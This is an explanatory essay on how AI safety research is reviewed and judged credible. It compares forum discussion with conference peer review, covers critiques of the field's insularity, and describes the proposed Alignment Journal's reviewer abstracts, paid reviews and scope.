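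Most people who answered the call suggested their own posts. One had never received any feedback on a post from an earlier year, and another said that a summary of a published paper had attracted little attention. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a post about when advanced AI might arrive. He considered it his most important post on the subject, but it had drawn less feedback than he expected. These few cases are self-selected, but they show that posts can get little or no feedback when nobody has to respond.

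Other people were less eager. One forum user thought the project useful but asked whether the reviewers would get authors' permission first. The user argued that public criticism can be very uncomfortable and that fear for their reputations already kept many people, including accomplished researchers, from posting. Criticism could be worse on a forum than on OpenReview, because an author's friends would actually read the review. People also use forums to share rough ideas, and they might stop if any post could attract a prominent negative review.

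One of the reviewers replied that peer review should not be private, and that anyone who publishes where other researchers are expected to respond should value a thoughtful review. The reviewer agreed that the group should routinely tell authors before publishing a review, and said it had more or less done this for its first two reviews by asking people what they wanted reviewed. The user still preferred that the group ask authors for permission rather than only notify them.

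The forum user johnswentworth had already suggested a way to combine the two. Exploratory posts would keep their tolerant audience, while authors who felt confident in an idea could invite people to attack it. Posts that survived would earn more trust. He volunteered five of his own posts. adamShimi had a similar plan, in which authors could request a review of more polished work and posts that passed would get a label. Authors who submit to ICLR make a comparable choice, since they know that the reviews will be public.

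An opt-in system would work less well for posts that many people already rely on. Kokotajlo suggested reviewing the posts with the most karma first, because mistakes in popular posts do the most harm. If reviewers needed permission, an author could decline review of an influential but mistaken post, and readers would have to depend on commenters to point out the mistake.

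## Does either kind of feedback make a safety paper more credible?

Outsiders who can't assess a safety paper themselves often judge it by where it appeared, so a conference acceptance makes it much more credible to them than a forum thread does, however carefully the commenters read it. But acceptance is only limited evidence that the results are right, because reviewers rarely repeat the experiments.

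### Which research gets counted

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers to find out what AI safety research covers. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers, which brought in some preprints. They list not searching LessWrong or the Alignment Forum as a limitation, and say a truly comprehensive analysis would include the forums.

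The omission matters for their conclusion. They found a wide range of practical safety work and argue that people should not equate the field with existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity. Of the eight types of risk they identified, noisy or unusual data was the most common and undesirable behaviour the least common. Research on undesirable behaviour includes work on whether an AI agent would let people correct it, a common subject on the forums, so a review that covered forum posts would probably have found more of it. The search terms also included "robust", which favours papers about noisy data. The review is a useful survey of peer-reviewed research, but its exclusion of forum work is not evidence that the work is bad.

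The preprint server arXiv has also made peer review matter more. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer-science section would consider review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review is not enough, because arXiv considers it generally less rigorous. At least one critic objected that workshops run by specialists now often give better reviews than the big conferences.

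404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them easy to produce with language models. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules, under which it had accepted such articles only occasionally.

arXiv's rule does not affect papers with new results, so the researchers with the lie-detecting probe could still post theirs. But safety researchers also write surveys, and position papers arguing that a risk deserves more attention. A conference or journal must now accept these before arXiv will, and a long, expert discussion on LessWrong doesn't count.

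### Distrust of a close-knit field

Some outsiders distrust the community around the forums as well as the lack of formal review. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that people interested in existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have formed a community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

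A computer-science student might join a campus reading group, follow debates on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, take a job at an AI company, and read papers about making language models safer on the same forums. If one community recruits researchers, shapes their values and circulates their papers, agreement among them is weaker evidence that a paper is sound than agreement among people who came to the subject separately.

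A LessWrong user posted the paper's abstract and introduction. Another user complained that the introduction was hard to read and its main point hard to find. The first user explained that the paper was someone else's, and neither of them discussed its argument.

Mainstream publishing also has critics. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage from that issue, according to which the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in computer-science publications. Someone who accepts this has less reason to treat a conference acceptance as an independent opinion.

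*The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar case to Ahmed and colleagues' in Transformer, a publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety. The article credits the forums with quick, detailed and good-faith discussion, but says that the field "gave up its guardrails and the inherited legitimacy of academia". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident beginners. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. A conference reviewer from that field might well recognise a reinvented method that forum readers with the same background as the author might miss.

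Safety researchers have practical reasons for avoiding peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Krueger had heard three other explanations: researchers already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. The first of these does not ease the concern that safety researchers talk mainly to each other.

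A reader replied to Transformer that researchers who cannot fund their own work always have to please someone, whether a company, a university or a donor. That is a fair point about funding, but it does not address the complaint that too few outsiders check the research.

### What acceptance and approval leave unchecked

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment research has almost no established practice of independent verification, in which someone other than the authors tests the main claim. Navaie ran a pilot to measure how often papers cite such a test, covering ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on testing models for unsafe behaviour, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break the central result, though nine discussed their limitations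 in substance.

Ten papers is a very small sample. With no positive cases among n papers, the upper end of the 95% interval Navaie uses is about 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 27.8% for ten papers, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers citing such a check. Navaie also classified the papers alone, despite proposing in the same article a code of practice that would require independent verification. A study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way.

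The pilot also misses any check made after publication. Wen and colleagues could not have cited the following year's critique of their RLHF paper, so the paper would score zero on this measure even though other researchers have since rerun part of it. To measure how much alignment research has been verified, a study would have to search for later replications of each paper.

Neither kind of feedback fills this gap by itself. ICLR's reviewers judge a paper's novelty and importance as well as its soundness, and they aren't required to run its code, so the RLHF paper could pass review even though its experiment left out most of each story.

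On a forum, fifty people may vote for a post, each assuming that somebody else has checked the numbers. In the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts*, one commenter doubted that extending LessWrong's annual review to the Alignment Forum would help much. The commenter thought that comments there did not engage very well with details, and that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper's details.

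Readers learn more from what reviewers and commenters wrote than from the decision or the score. If a reviewer asks for a control experiment and the authors publish the result, readers have a specific reason to trust the claim. A comment by someone who has rerun the code gives them a better reason.

### A journal that tries to combine the two

The Alignment Journal is a new peer-reviewed journal that aims to have the prestige of a machine-learning conference, the speed of online publication and the thoroughness of an excellent traditional journal. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, its managing editors, are leading the launch. Its founders have complaints about all the existing options:

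- **Conferences** favour short-term gains in what AI can do over long-term understanding, and draw on reviewers who are "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated".
- **Workshops** sometimes support good alignment research, but they filter it poorly, cost a lot to attend and do not give authors a formal publication for their careers.
- **Forums and preprints** are very fast, and a few papers get deep scrutiny, but most get no expert review. Universities treat such reviewing as informal, so experts usually get no reward for it.

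These opinions come from people promoting a new journal, though some Alignment Forum authors have also complained of getting too little feedback.

An earlier forum post, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, proposed a journal with named reviewers and published reviews, arguing that anonymity is nearly impossible in a small field anyway. Several commenters doubted that a journal would help. One argued that a venue certifies quality only if it is prestigious, and that a new journal would start with little prestige. Another recalled safety researchers saying that a paper in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence was probably not worth reading. A third feared that a separate journal would cut the field off further from mainstream AI research.

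The Alignment Journal has tried to answer the prestige objection by recruiting well-known people. Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, and its advisers include Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. These names may impress outsiders, but they will also want to see what the journal publishes.

### Confidential discussion and a public summary

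Under the founders' tentative plan, reviewers stay anonymous and their discussion with the authors stays confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. It also publishes a "reviewer abstract", one to three paragraphs in which a reviewer tells potential readers what the paper contributes, where it is weak, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Reviewers may sign the abstract or, if the editor agrees, leave it anonymous.

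The founders think fully public review makes people less honest and more combative, and that the transcript is hard to use because it wanders and may contain objections that the participants settle later. Publishing the discussion would also let outsiders use AI to guess who the reviewers are, a serious worry after the ICLR leak. Rao and colleagues' survey gives only limited support to the claim about honesty, since most respondents said openness did not change how critical they were. The complaint about the transcript is more convincing, because someone deciding whether to read a paper will get more from three good paragraphs than from four reviews and a month of replies.

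Readers can't follow a dispute themselves, as they could when the RLHF paper's critics and authors answered each other on one page. The founders admit this, and that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper. Authors don't have to endorse the abstract, but if they object to its wording and can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper and nothing appears. An editor who wants to keep a good paper therefore has a reason to soften the criticism.

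The journal would publish abstracts only for accepted papers. Because it plans to list papers under review, outsiders could later work out which ones were rejected or withdrawn. Those papers might then face resubmission bias, with no published reviews to show the objections.

### The ODYSSEY trial and paid reviewing

The founders tried reviewer abstracts and payments for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on the mathematics of alignment. A reviewer could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. Reviewing a paper cost around $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus one abstract.

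The three sample abstracts are candid. One reviewer called a result about neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. Another warned that a decision theory paper's proofs might disappoint readers who wanted new mathematics, and that its theorems needed strong assumptions. A third pointed out that a model of how general abilities emerge did not explain why they appeared so suddenly. These abstracts are much more informative than the word "accepted", but the founders chose them to show the idea at its best.

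The founders had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the abstracts, but found very little conflict. First reports arrived promptly, while replies after the conference were slower. The founders could not tell how much the offer of payment had helped, because reviewers were also hurrying to meet the conference deadline. When they described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme.

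For the journal, they expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and about $3,000 per paper. Their example fee starts at $100 plus $20 per page. It doubles for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper it works out as follows:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review with abstract, two weeks early |
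|---|---|---|
| Base fee, $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | none | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

The founders compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that they say a typical American research paper costs to produce. But they list several objections. Reviewers may quarrel with editors over what counts as excellent, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may reward their friends. Other academics may see the scheme as one more way for researchers to pocket charitable money, which would damage the credibility the journal is meant to provide. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept payment. They could have the fee donated to charity, though the founders concede this is a much weaker incentive. The founders say they will change or drop the payments if they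 cause trouble.

Money may buy a closer reading, but $1,500 would not pay for months of rerunning experiments like those in the RLHF paper. The journal's rules help more modestly, by asking reviewers to count it against an empirical paper if others would struggle to reproduce the result, and to warn readers in the reviewer abstract when the authors have not shared the necessary code or data.

The Alignment Journal also plans to have AI check papers for errors before an editor sends them to reviewers. It may later give reviewers an AI-written report, but only after they submit their own, so it doesn't influence them. Its founders cite a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave all 22,977 papers in full review a labelled AI review without a score. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and the lead was among the largest for finding technical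 errors. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things people would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. AI reports could make acceptance a better sign of quality, but a report on a manuscript can't replace repeating the experiment.

### Which papers the journal would turn away

Many empirical safety papers would not reach a reviewer at the Alignment Journal. According to its scope statement, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors will normally reject benchmark papers without review, as well as tests of what models can do or tend to do that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. The same applies to attacks and defences that ignore theory, and to interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

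The lie-detecting probe would probably fail this last test if its authors reported only that it worked on certain models. They would have a better chance if they also proved when a probe can distinguish lying from a change of topic. The editors welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", so some experiments qualify, but the boundary is unclear. They also want refutations of published results. A critique like Golechha and colleagues', which showed that a whole method finds patterns in random data, seems a better fit than one that reports a bug in a single experiment.

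The journal therefore offers little to authors whose work is mainly experimental, who will still depend on conferences for formal recognition. Around September 2026 it was just beginning to invite selected authors to submit, and it planned to open to everyone in October. It had not yet published any papers, and the main evidence for its design was the small ODYSSEY trial.
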